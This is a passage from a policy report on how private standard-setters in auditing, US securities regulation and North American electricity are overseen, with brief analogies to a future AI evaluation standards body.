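The Monitoring Group sits above the PIOB, appoints its members and reviews whether the whole system works. It has seven members (Monitoring Group, 2026): the European Commission, the World Bank, the Financial Stability Board, and the international bodies for bank supervisors, insurance supervisors, securities regulators and audit regulators. Only the Commission regulates a market of its own. A national audit regulator that objects to a standard must persuade its international association, which must persuade the Monitoring Group, which can then raise the matter with the PIOB. The chain is shorter for accounting standards, where nine public authorities sit on the IFRS Monitoring Board themselves.

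Countries can still exert influence through individuals. Sarasin & Partners, an investment firm, pointed out in *Audit Standard Setting Boards' Strategic Positioning for 2028–2031* (2026) that the Monitoring Group's chair, formally a nominee of the securities regulators' association, was an SEC official. As with accounting standards, an American official thus helps oversee rules that the US does not apply to its own listed companies.

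The PIOB, the lower layer, does most of the oversight. It appoints the members of the two boards, observes their meetings and decides whether to certify each standard.

### One standard, from draft to certificate

The ethics board's standard on sustainability assurance covers people who check what companies publish about climate change and similar matters. The PIOB's *The value of independent oversight* describes how it oversaw work on the standard. Before each quarterly meeting of the ethics board, PIOB staff read the papers and wrote a memo for the PIOB member who would observe. The observer watched how board members dealt with outsiders' comments and could speak up if they were overlooking the public interest. After the meeting, the observer wrote a second memo, which the PIOB discussed with the ethics board's chair. The PIOB then published an updated list of its concerns, which became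 the starting point for the next quarter.

The ethics board approved the standard in December 2024, and the PIOB certified it in January 2025. The PIOB certifies a standard when it judges that the board followed due process and that the standard is responsive to the public interest. It assesses responsiveness using a published framework, which gives most weight to investors, lenders and others who rely on audited accounts.

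After certification, the PIOB asked the ethics board to learn from early use of the standard and, ideally, to simplify it. By June 2026 the ethics board had an advisory group monitoring implementation and had asked its staff for more guidance on first-time use, according to *International and Other Activities* (2026), a briefing by APESB, which sets ethics standards for Australian accountants.

No government has to approve a standard during this process. Countries decide afterwards whether to adopt it, and some write their own versions. APESB notes that in June 2026 the UK's audit regulator revised three of its national versions to make auditors' reports shorter and clearer.

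If the PIOB refuses a certificate, it must publish its reasons, and the board then decides whether to revise the standard. A refusal is not strictly a veto, because the board keeps the final say over approving and withdrawing standards, but it would give every national regulator a public reason not to adopt the standard.

### What regulators wanted to change

The Monitoring Group began reviewing the system in 2015 and consulted the public in 2017. It published its conclusions in *Strengthening the International Audit and Ethics Standard-Setting System* (2020). One concern was that standards might not keep up with changes in auditing and business, and another was that the public interest did not carry enough weight. The most contentious concern was the profession's influence. IFAC funded the boards and ran the nominations, while audit firms and accountancy bodies supplied most of the members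 and many of the consultation responses.

The Monitoring Group described these as perceptions and did not identify particular standards that the profession had skewed in its own favour. This weakens the case for reform only slightly, because users of a standard can rarely tell whether its writers favoured themselves and have to judge partly by who the writers were and who paid them.

Under the recommendations, each board has 16 paid members, of whom at most five may be audit practitioners. Issuing a standard takes a two-thirds majority, or 11 votes on a full board, so the other 11 members can pass a standard even if all five practitioners vote against it. If two of the other seats were empty, however, a standard would need ten of the remaining 14 votes, and the five practitioners could block it. The Monitoring Group foresaw such problems and left them to the boards' operating procedures.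 Finding non-practitioners can take time. In June 2026 the PIOB's nominations committee extended the deadline for two such seats on the ethics board.

The definition of a practitioner is fairly narrow, covering only people affiliated with an accounting firm in the four years before appointment. A partner who left five years earlier does not count towards the limit, nor does an official of a national accountancy body who has not recently worked for a firm. People from the wider profession could therefore hold more than five seats.

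Most of the changes to the structure had happened by 2026, but the changes to funding lagged behind:

| Recommendation | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Move the boards out of IFAC | Done in January 2023 |
| Give nominations to the PIOB | Done; first appointments took effect in January 2023 |
| Certify each standard separately and in public | Done since 2023 |
| Have ten members on the PIOB | Six listed; recruiting up to five for January 2027 |
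| Cut the profession's share of the PIOB's budget below half | Done by 2023, but with no secure replacement |
| Fund the boards from a wide range of sources | Not done; IFAC supplied 98% of contributions in 2024 |

The boards are now part of the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit (IFEA), a non-profit company registered in Delaware. Its members are the Monitoring Group, the PIOB and IFAC. According to *2024 and 2023 Financial Statements* (2025), the PIOB nominates four of the foundation's six trustees and IFAC nominates two. IFAC also has a contract to supply office space, finance, personnel and other support services until 2028.

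### The profession's objections

IFAC initially objected to how the regulators were proceeding. In its response to the 2017 consultation, it said that the proposals left out critical issues and that any reform needed broad support from all the main parties. It later hired the law firm Gibson Dunn to analyse the 179 responses.

Broad support is useful because countries adopt these standards voluntarily, and accountancy bodies do much of the work to get them adopted. But requiring it would have given the profession something close to a veto over its own supervision. The Monitoring Group replied, in effect, that the public interest is not the sum of everyone's submissions. Some groups lack the resources to study a draft and answer at length, even though they have as much at stake as those that do. The regulators still negotiated, and the final version kept enough of the old system for IFAC to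 welcome it as preserving existing strengths.

The other objection is that a board with too few practitioners may write rules that fail in practice, because people who carry out audits know which procedures find errors and which merely add paperwork. In *Strategic Plan 2026 2030* (2026), IFAC's chief executive, Lee White, was still asking for future standards to reflect the practitioner's voice. The regulators had tried to address this concern by reserving room for five practitioners and calling for a larger technical staff, which would also make the boards less dependent on outside advisers. The foundation's average headcount rose from 24 in 2023 to 32 in 2024, but staff are expensive, and the profession was paying for them.

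### Who pays

IFEA received $19.3 million in contributions in 2024. IFAC provided $19.0 million of this, including money from the large audit networks, and the Australian Treasury gave the other $0.3 million for work on sustainability. IFEA paid about $3.5 million back to IFAC for support services. IFAC's *2026 Annual Business Plan* (2026) allocates 63% of its budget to developing standards and related work, a category that also includes public-sector accounting and education.

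The trustees decide how to spend the money, so IFAC cannot cut off funding for a particular project. But IFAC and the foundation agree on IFAC's total contribution each year, subject to approval by IFAC's own board and council. At the end of 2024, the foundation's surplus would have covered less than four months of its costs. The accounts contain no sign that IFAC has used this leverage, and its contribution rose by almost 4% that year. Even without a threat, though, a board that depends on IFAC for next year's funding may be cautious.

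The PIOB now relies less on the accounting profession for funding, and its finances are less secure as a result. IFAC's share of its budget fell from 64% in 2022 to 26% in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Activities of the IFRS Foundation, EFRAG and PIOB in 2024* (2025). Other sponsors did not fill the gap, so the six largest audit networks made a one-off payment of €500,000. Counting that payment, the profession supplied about 46% of the PIOB's €2.5 million budget in 2024, just below the regulators' limit of half. IFAC planned to stop contributing after 2025, and the Commission warned of another shortfall unless new sponsors came forward.

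Regulators have been slow to fund the independence they asked for. The Commission gave €350,000 in 2024, and Spain provides the PIOB's offices. Switzerland's audit regulator contributed much less, €10,000 in 2020, as the PIOB reported in *News*. Each authority benefits from independent oversight whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let others pay. The audit firms have more to lose if the international system fails, which helps explain why they keep paying.

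### Does checking every standard give more assurance?

The PIOB follows each standard much more closely than the IFRS Monitoring Board does, which gives outsiders a fuller record. They can read the PIOB's concerns at each stage, see whether the standard-setting board responded, and compare the final text with those concerns. A regulator deciding whether to adopt the standard can use this record even if it disagrees with the PIOB's conclusion.

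The certificate itself probably adds less. The PIOB lists 11 certifications from 2023 to 2025 and mentions no refusals. The Monitoring Group had predicted that refusals would be very unlikely because the PIOB would raise problems while the board could still fix them. That is a reasonable way to work, but an overseer that never pressed hard would probably also have refused nothing. The published lists of concerns are better evidence of which explanation is right.

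The PIOB also may not refuse a certificate over a technical disagreement. This rule protects the boards from an overseer that wants to write the standards itself, but technical and public-interest questions often overlap. Suppose a standard lets auditors check 20 transactions for signs of fraud when checking 60 would catch far more. That number is not purely technical, and neither is the number of attempts in an AI evaluation. The PIOB could properly ask whether the board had considered the investors whom a missed fraud would hurt, but it would struggle to reject the standard simply because it preferred 60.

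The PIOB also judges boards whose members it appointed and whose drafts it commented on. Refusing a certificate would suggest that its own earlier work had failed. Separate bodies for appointments and certification would reduce this conflict, but they would cost more, and the PIOB already has trouble funding itself.

The PIOB's final check takes little time. It certified the sustainability ethics standard the month after the board's vote. The PIOB does most of its work while standards are being drafted, although a concern that emerges at one quarterly meeting may not get a proper answer until the next. That delay is tolerable for audit standards, which take years to write, but it would be a bigger problem for AI evaluation standards because the models they cover change much faster. For auditing, the expense of oversight is a bigger drawback than the delay. The PIOB's budget is about a sixth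 of what the two boards and their support services cost.

It is harder to tell whether the reforms have improved audits. Thomson Reuters reported results from a survey by the international association of audit regulators, whose members inspect a sample of audits each year. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025. Most of the fall came before the reforms took effect, and the rise came afterwards. But these figures mainly measure whether auditors followed the standards, not how good the standards were. A finding means the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. Sarasin & Partners also noted that 91% of the inspections in the latest survey concerned accounts for 2023 or 2024, too early for most of the newly certified standards to have had much effect.

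### A possible merger

In January 2026 White said he was working with the Monitoring Group to integrate the PIOB into a reshaped IFEA. A merger could save money and remove some duplication, since the PIOB already nominates most of the foundation's trustees. It would also put the PIOB inside the organisation it oversees, and the profession still pays for nearly all of that organisation's work. Whether the PIOB could then refuse a certificate as freely as it can now would depend on who appointed its members and whether it had its own budget.

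IFEA had expected any changes to take effect in 2026. In March, however, the Monitoring Group extended the terms of the PIOB's chair and three other members to the end of 2027. In June it advertised for up to five members to serve three-year terms from January 2027, which suggests it expected to need a PIOB for some time.

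## How the US securities regulator supervises private rule-makers

A single agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises the bodies that write US rules for accounting, stockbroking and auditing, whereas international audit standards pass through two layers of oversight made up of officials from many organisations. The SEC controls some of these US bodies much more tightly than others. It recognises the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) as the source of American accounting rules and rarely interferes with individual standards. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers, needs the SEC's approval for almost every rule. The SEC also appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors, and approves its budget.

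FINRA is the best-known American self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a public regulator. Some proposals for an AI standards authority use FINRA as a model.

| | FASB | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its board | Trustees of its parent foundation | Member firms and the board itself | The SEC |
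| Who pays | Listed companies, through a levy | Member firms | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy |
| Must the SEC approve each rule? | No | Yes, with minor exceptions | Yes |
| Can the SEC dismiss board members? | No | Only for misconduct or neglect, after a hearing | Yes, without giving a cause |

### Recognising the accounting board

The SEC has had the power to write accounting rules for listed companies since the 1930s, but it has mostly relied on private bodies. When FASB began work in 1973, the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative unless it decided otherwise. That was only the agency's own policy. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress put conditions on such recognition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). Section 108, headed *Accounting Standards*, lets the SEC recognise a body's standards as "generally accepted"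 if the body passes these tests:

- It is a private organisation.
- Its trustees serve the public interest, and most of them do not work for an audit firm and have not done so in the past two years.
- Its money comes from a levy that the Act creates.
- It has procedures for dealing promptly, by majority vote, with new accounting problems and business practices.
- It considers the need to keep standards current, and how far agreement with international standards would serve investors.
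- The SEC judges it capable of improving financial reporting and protecting investors.

The body must also publish an annual report with audited accounts. Officials can check most of these points without judging any accounting standard. Only the last test requires a broad judgement, and it would give the SEC grounds to withdraw recognition if FASB's work deteriorated. The limit on auditors applies only to the trustees, so the Act allows them to appoint a board made up of former auditors.

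Under section 109, listed companies pay the levy roughly in proportion to their market value, and they cannot withhold payment over a standard they dislike. The IFRS Foundation, whose funding the SEC criticised in 2025, has to ask for contributions. The levy cannot exceed FASB's budgeted costs, and the SEC reviews the amount each year. This makes FASB dependent on the SEC rather than on the companies it writes rules for.

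In its policy statement recognising FASB under the Act, the SEC (2003) noted that it could still recognise other bodies or write accounting rules itself. The SEC has said it rarely refuses a FASB standard, partly because it supports the board's independence. The best-known refusal concerned a 1977 FASB standard that told oil and gas companies to treat the cost of a dry well as an immediate expense. Smaller exploration companies, many of which spread that cost over years, protested that the change would depress their profits and make it harder to raise money. In 1978 the SEC let companies use either method, and FASB suspended its requirement the following year.

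The levy does not protect FASB from Congress either. In March 2009, while banks were reporting heavy losses, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair to relax the rules on valuing assets at market prices or Congress would act itself. FASB relaxed them three weeks later, much as the IASB had given way to European governments in October 2008.

### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

In 1938 Congress chose to have associations of brokers, supervised by the SEC, police brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges. It preferred this to a larger SEC, according to *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit on a challenge to FINRA. To register with the SEC, an association must show that it can enforce its rules and that its members have a fair say in choosing directors. It must also have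 at least one director from outside the industry to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. Since 1983 nearly every broker has had to join such an association. FINRA is now the only one, so a firm that it expels generally has to leave the business.

FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, and the board appoints the public ones. The government neither chooses FINRA's leaders nor funds it, as appeals judge Chad Readler noted in *Smith v. SEC* (2026).

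The government's influence comes mainly from its review of FINRA's rules. A new rule normally goes through these steps:

1. FINRA files the proposed rule with the SEC, with its reasons.
2. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if it extends the deadline, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens proceedings to decide whether to reject it.
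4. If it opens proceedings, it has 180 days from publication to decide, or 240 with an extension.
5. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved.

The SEC must approve a proposal that is consistent with securities law, even if it would have written the rule differently. Minor changes, including many fee changes, take effect on filing, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC cannot block a FINRA proposal by never deciding, because the proposal is approved automatically if the SEC has not decided within about eight months. That would be a long wait for an AI evaluation standard, but an uncontroversial proposal can pass within 45 days.

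The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's existing rules after a public consultation, but it has wide discretion over whether to act. In 2021 Thrivent, a financial group that sells insurance linked to investments, asked the SEC to remove or amend three arbitration rules that prevent brokers from forcing customers to take disputes to a forum of the broker's choice. The SEC refused in March 2025 in a three-paragraph letter, explaining that its staff were busy with other matters. Judge Millett (2026), in *Thrivent Financial for Lutherans v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, sent the decision back because those reasons could have applied to any petition. According to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026), the court declined to order the SEC to change the rules, and declined to strike them down because the 60-day limit for challenging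 their original approval had passed long ago. The SEC therefore has to give its own reasons for refusing a petition, but Thrivent needed more than four years and a lawsuit to establish this.

In disciplinary cases, an internal FINRA panel normally decides first. The firm can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC, which does its own review and can uphold, change or cancel the decision. The firm can then appeal to a federal appeals court. FINRA cannot sue to enforce its own penalties, as Readler pointed out, so it needs the SEC if a firm refuses to pay.

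### The audit board and its owner

The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. Because it is closer to the SEC than FASB and FINRA are, a new administration can change it much more easily.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further and abolish the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because its rules bar measures with little bearing on the budget from such bills. The SEC has since used its existing powers to reshape the board.

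Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025) cites this to show how much control the SEC has. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52%, and other members' pay by 42%. Eight days later the SEC (2026) named a new chair, Jim Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the audit firm EY. The three other new members included the US government's chief statistician and the head of the agency that supervises credit unions.

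In June the PCAOB proposed withdrawing some of its 2024 standards on how audit firms control quality, including one requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). It was also preparing to close its investor advocate's office, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But it revised its plans after holding its first public consultation on them, according to *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026).

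Meanwhile, the SEC was hiring for its own unit to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a possible sign that the agency would replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. A practical argument for this change is that the PCAOB must keep its investigations confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that audit firms drag cases out to delay the publicity.

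Voters may want lighter regulation of auditors, and SEC control gives an elected government a way to provide it. But that control also makes the rules less stable. In 2021, under a chair appointed by a Democratic president, the SEC removed an earlier PCAOB chair, William Duhnke. Audit firms can reasonably expect their rules to change when the administration does, which weakens their incentive to invest in complying with any one version.

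### Why American law requires supervision

The SEC can dismiss PCAOB members at will because of a Supreme Court ruling, *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally allowed the SEC to remove them only for good cause. A small Nevada audit firm that the PCAOB had inspected and a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund, challenged this restriction. The Act describes the PCAOB as a private corporation, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The court held by five votes to four that PCAOB members had too much protection. The president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause, and they in turn could remove PCAOB members only for good cause, so the president could not properly answer for what the PCAOB did. The court struck out the members' protection and left the PCAOB in place.

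FINRA is a private body whose leaders the government does not appoint, so its critics also rely on the private nondelegation doctrine. An appeal court decision quoted in Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* explains that a private body may aid a federal agency that keeps authority over how a law is implemented, but may not create the law or have full discretion over regulations. In 1940, the Supreme Court accepted an arrangement in which private coal industry boards aided a federal commission. The commission could approve, reject or modify what the boards proposed, according to *The Fifth Circuit’s Holding in National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025).

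The doctrine limited FINRA's powers in the case of Alpine Securities, a broker that had raised an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. A FINRA panel ordered it to stop charging unreasonable fees. FINRA later accused the firm of breaking that order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track case to expel it. Under FINRA's rules, the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine might have gone out of business while waiting. The D.C. Circuit held in November 2024 that expelling the firm before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. It let the fast-track hearing proceed and did not finally decide whether FINRA's structure was lawful.

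FINRA then changed its rules to require SEC review before any fast-track expulsion, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In April 2026 a lower court judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the remaining case, stressing that the SEC could modify FINRA's rules and review its disciplinary decisions, as Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported. Alpine's lawyers planned another appeal.

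Horseracing is a clearer example of how the lawfulness of private rules can depend on supervision. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, could reject rules that conflicted with the law but could not rewrite them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeal court, held that this gave the private body too much power. Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules itself, as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit then accepted the rule-making, as did the two other appeal courts that considered it.

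Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether the horseracing body's enforcement powers are constitutional. The body can investigate, impose fines and ask federal courts to enforce its penalties. The Fifth Circuit concluded that the body, not the FTC, was in charge of enforcement (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider after upholding a telecoms subsidy scheme in which a private company estimates costs and a federal agency makes the decisions. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion in June 2026, according to *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional* (Thornton, 2026). The Sixth Circuit had ruled the other way in December 2025. By August 2026, Oklahoma and other challengers had asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and the federal government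 had filed a response, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate et al., 2026).

Even on the more permissive view, private rules can be made binding only if the government supervises them. Anyone may publish a voluntary AI evaluation standard, but a law ordering developers to obey whatever a private body wrote, with no agency able to review or change the rules, would be vulnerable in court. An agency could avoid much of the problem by studying one published version and adopting it under its own powers. Adopting later versions automatically would be riskier. The exact boundary is uncertain because the Supreme Court last struck down a law under the private nondelegation doctrine in 1936.

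Stronger supervision can create a different constitutional problem. FINRA argues both that it is subordinate to the SEC and that, because it is private, the rules on appointing and removing government officers do not apply to it. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) objects that it cannot be both. The two claims are compatible, because a private assistant can work under close public direction. But if the government began appointing FINRA's board, courts would have more reason to treat FINRA as part of the government, like the PCAOB.

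FINRA's punishments may also be unlawful despite SEC review. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. In *Smith v. SEC*, Judge Readler suggested that a businessman whom FINRA had sanctioned for fraud might have had the same right if he had claimed it in time (AltsWire, *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers*). In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to fine people through its own process (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). A standard-setter that left punishment to public regulators would avoid most of these disputes.

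### Does FINRA serve its members?

Brokers pay for FINRA and elect part of its board, so one would expect it to be lenient with them. The best statistical evidence comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), which found that 7% of US advisers between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct. About a third of those were repeat offenders, and advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA could have removed more of them from the industry.

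These figures do not show that a public agency would have done better, because the economists did not compare FINRA with one. They could study the problem largely because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, which customers can also use to avoid repeat offenders. FINRA also acted against members' interests in the cases that reached the courts. It tried to expel Alpine over charges to customers, and it refused to let Thrivent impose its own arbitration scheme. These cases are evidence against the idea that FINRA simply protects brokers, though they are weaker evidence of how it treats the largest firms.

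Many of FINRA's critics in court make the opposite complaint, that it is too powerful and too slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which campaigns against the power of federal agencies, describes the case of Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA penalised after a four-year investigation. Black waited another four years for the SEC to decide an appeal, and two more while both bodies reconsidered part of the case. On this account, the SEC caused at least as much of the delay as FINRA. Such delays make a right of appeal less useful, because a firm may have closed before its appeal is decided.

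Critics also doubt that the SEC's review is thorough. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC works from a record that FINRA's own process compiled, with fewer chances to present evidence than a court would allow. Howell answered that the SEC, and then an appeal court, can overturn the result. Their review protects a broker against a wrong decision on the evidence in the record, but it helps less if the broker never had a fair chance to present evidence.

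In July 2026 FINRA appeared open to outside recommendations for changing how it enforces its rules, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Experts told Law360 that firms could get more transparency, more chances to defend themselves and easier credit for cooperating. These changes would address some of the brokers' complaints. Faster cases would benefit investors, who might still lose out if firms could easily reduce deserved penalties by cooperating.

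### What does not carry over to an international body

FINRA is powerful because American law requires most brokers to join it before they can do business. An international AI body could not bar a developer from any market by expelling it. National regulators would have to do that, and a developer barred in one country might still sell its model in another.

The SEC's power to rewrite rules also depends on no other regulator having the same power. If a dozen national regulators each had it, developers could face a dozen different versions of one test. The regulators could keep the standard uniform by exercising the power jointly, but they would need a way to resolve disagreements, and if they required consensus, a single objector could delay an urgent change. One regulator acting alone would be quicker, but other countries would have to let a foreign government write their rules. The PCAOB's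 experience suggests that they would be right to hesitate, because an election in that country could change who ran the standard-setter and how much it could spend.

The US arrangements for funding and legal challenges would also be hard to reproduce internationally. Each participating country would have to pass its own law to copy FASB's levy, and any country that did not could use the standards without paying. No common court could review the international body as American courts review the SEC and FINRA. A developer could usually challenge only its own regulator's decision to adopt a standard, and a ruling in one country would not bind the others.

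Recognition modelled on section 108 would be easier to reproduce. Several governments could recognise the same body under the same published tests, and each could keep the right to reject a standard. But they would have to coordinate the tests. Section 108 requires the body to be private and funded from one particular source, so a body built to satisfy it might fail in a country that insisted on public members or public funding.

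## North American electricity: one standard-setter recognised on both sides of a border

The United States and eight Canadian provinces take their rules for running the high-voltage grid from the same private body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards cover, for example, how companies keep trees away from power lines, train control-room staff and protect their computers from attack. Each government recognises NERC under its own law and decides for itself when a standard becomes binding. The US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject but cannot write the text itself.

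### How voluntary guidance became law

Electricity companies set up NERC's predecessor in 1968, after a large blackout in the north-east in 1965. Its guidance was voluntary. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by two FERC lawyers, describes a system that relied on peer pressure and on each company's interest in its neighbours' competence. By 1997 a government task force and an expert panel convened by NERC had both concluded that the voluntary system would not survive competition between companies that used to cooperate. NERC led the drafting of a bill to make standards mandatory, borrowing heavily from the way the SEC supervises self-regulatory organisations, but Congress repeatedly failed to pass it.

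On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and control room operators, whose alarms had failed, did not notice in time. The resulting blackout spread across eight states and into Ontario, affected about 50 million people and cost roughly $10 billion. A joint US-Canadian investigation found that several companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules, according to FERC's *Statement* (2007). In 2005, Congress put NERC's bill into the Energy Policy Act almost word for word.

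The resulting law, section 215 of the Federal Power Act, lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce standards for the grid. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* requires that organisation to be independent of the companies it regulates while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors. It must also divide its costs fairly among electricity users, follow due process, and seek recognition in Canada and Mexico. Congress declared that the organisation is not part of the US government, which probably made it easier for Canadian provinces to accept. FERC certified NERC in 2006. Companies that break an approved standard now risk penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

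### From draft to binding rule

Anyone can propose a standard. A committee elected by the industry and other interested groups decides whether to take it up, and a team made up mostly of volunteers from electricity companies writes a draft. NERC publishes the draft for 45 days of comment and holds a vote in the last ten days. If the draft fails, the team revises it for another vote, sometimes several times. A draft that passes goes to NERC's independent board, which files it with FERC and the Canadian authorities.

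FERC may approve a standard that it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition, where an industry body might favour its own members. The Act sets no deadline for FERC's decision.

FERC's ruling on the first batch of 107 standards, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), shows the responses open to it:

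| FERC's response | What happens next | Standards in the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The standard takes effect | 27 |
| Approve and order improvements | The standard takes effect while NERC works on the changes | 56 |
| Ask for more information | The standard does not bind while FERC waits | 24 |
| Send it back | NERC must reconsider, and the standard does not bind | 0 |

FERC has rarely sent anything back since then, returning only three standards, three interpretations and one definition by 2025, according to First and Faugust. Returning a standard leaves the grid without the new rule, so FERC usually prefers to put an imperfect standard into force and order corrections. The EU could not order corrections to IAS 39 and could only leave out the parts it disliked.

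### Ordering a standard without writing it

One clause lets FERC require a new or modified standard on "a specific matter". FERC issued more than 330 such instructions on the first batch of standards alone, and 819 in total by March 2016. Companies complained that FERC was dictating the content of standards and that their engineers had no time for their ordinary jobs. FERC, in turn, complained about delays. In 2007 NERC had said it could develop most standards in 12 months and complicated ones in 15, but the average was 21.7 months. After three years NERC had responded to only about 15% of the instructions on the first batch.

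The dispute peaked in March 2010, when FERC told NERC to change its rules so that industry votes could not hold up a response to a FERC order indefinitely, as they had in one project. NERC and the trade associations objected that FERC was taking over the writing of standards and ignoring its duty to give due weight to NERC's expertise. FERC answered that NERC had to respond to its orders but could choose how, and that if an order suggested a solution, NERC could propose another that worked equally well. FERC also held that due weight is not a presumption in NERC's favour, because FERC has nothing to weigh unless NERC gives a technical explanation.

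This is a sensible division of labour, although a very detailed order can leave the standard-setter little to decide. In AI, a regulator might object that a test giving a model ten attempts misses too many rare abilities, and suggest a hundred attempts as one remedy. The standard-setter could keep the ten if it showed that better prompting would catch as much, but it could not keep its old rule without explaining why.

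Section 321 of NERC's rules lets its board act when the normal process does not produce a response to a FERC order. The board can return the draft with instructions, hold a technical conference followed by a vote that needs only 60% approval, or have NERC's staff or the standards committee prepare a draft. The board did not use the rule for more than a decade.

### What a deadline can do

In April 2013, attackers with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. On 7 March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security. NERC shortened its comment and voting periods and filed the standard on 23 May. This took 77 days, less than an eighth of its earlier average. FERC approved the standard on 20 November, eight and a half months after its order.

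The process was fast partly because the attack had made the danger hard to dispute and the standard left companies to choose their own protections. Companies had to identify substations whose loss could destabilise the grid, have an outsider check the list, and draw up security plans. But the text covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC ordered NERC to delete that word because companies might use it to leave important sites off their lists. NERC has kept revising the standard, and a fourth version was up for adoption at its board's meeting in June 2026, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026).

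### Who votes

Voters on a draft standard belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. At least 75% of those who sign up for a ballot must respond, and approval takes two-thirds of the weighted vote. A segment with ten or more voters has full weight, and a smaller one has a tenth of that weight per voter. This stops a large segment from outvoting the others by numbers alone, but it helps electricity users only if enough of them take part.

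Low turnout in the segments that support a draft can let three opposing segments block it. If all ten segments have full weight and three vote solidly against a draft, it still passes, because the other seven supply 70% of the vote. But if four of those seven have only five voters each, each of the four carries half weight. The total weight then falls from ten to eight, the supporters supply five of the eight, or 62.5%, and the draft fails.

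The example is realistic. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper by a task force on reforming the process, reported that four segments had never reached full weight and that the two for electricity users were chronically short of members. The pool of voters had shrunk by 15% between 2017 and 2024. A company may also vote in every segment it qualifies for, so a utility that owns power lines, runs generators and supplies households gets several votes. A company's votes sometimes contradicted each other or its own management's position, and some people voted no because they had not read the draft.

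The hundreds of improvements FERC has ordered suggest that industry approval was a poor guide to whether a standard was good enough. Many companies that answered the task force's survey nevertheless wanted to keep the two-thirds threshold for industry votes as a protection against poorly supported standards. NERC also argues that involving companies early produces better rules and that few standards face a challenge after filing, but companies have less reason to challenge a text they have already had the chance to weaken.

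### Ten years of winter storms

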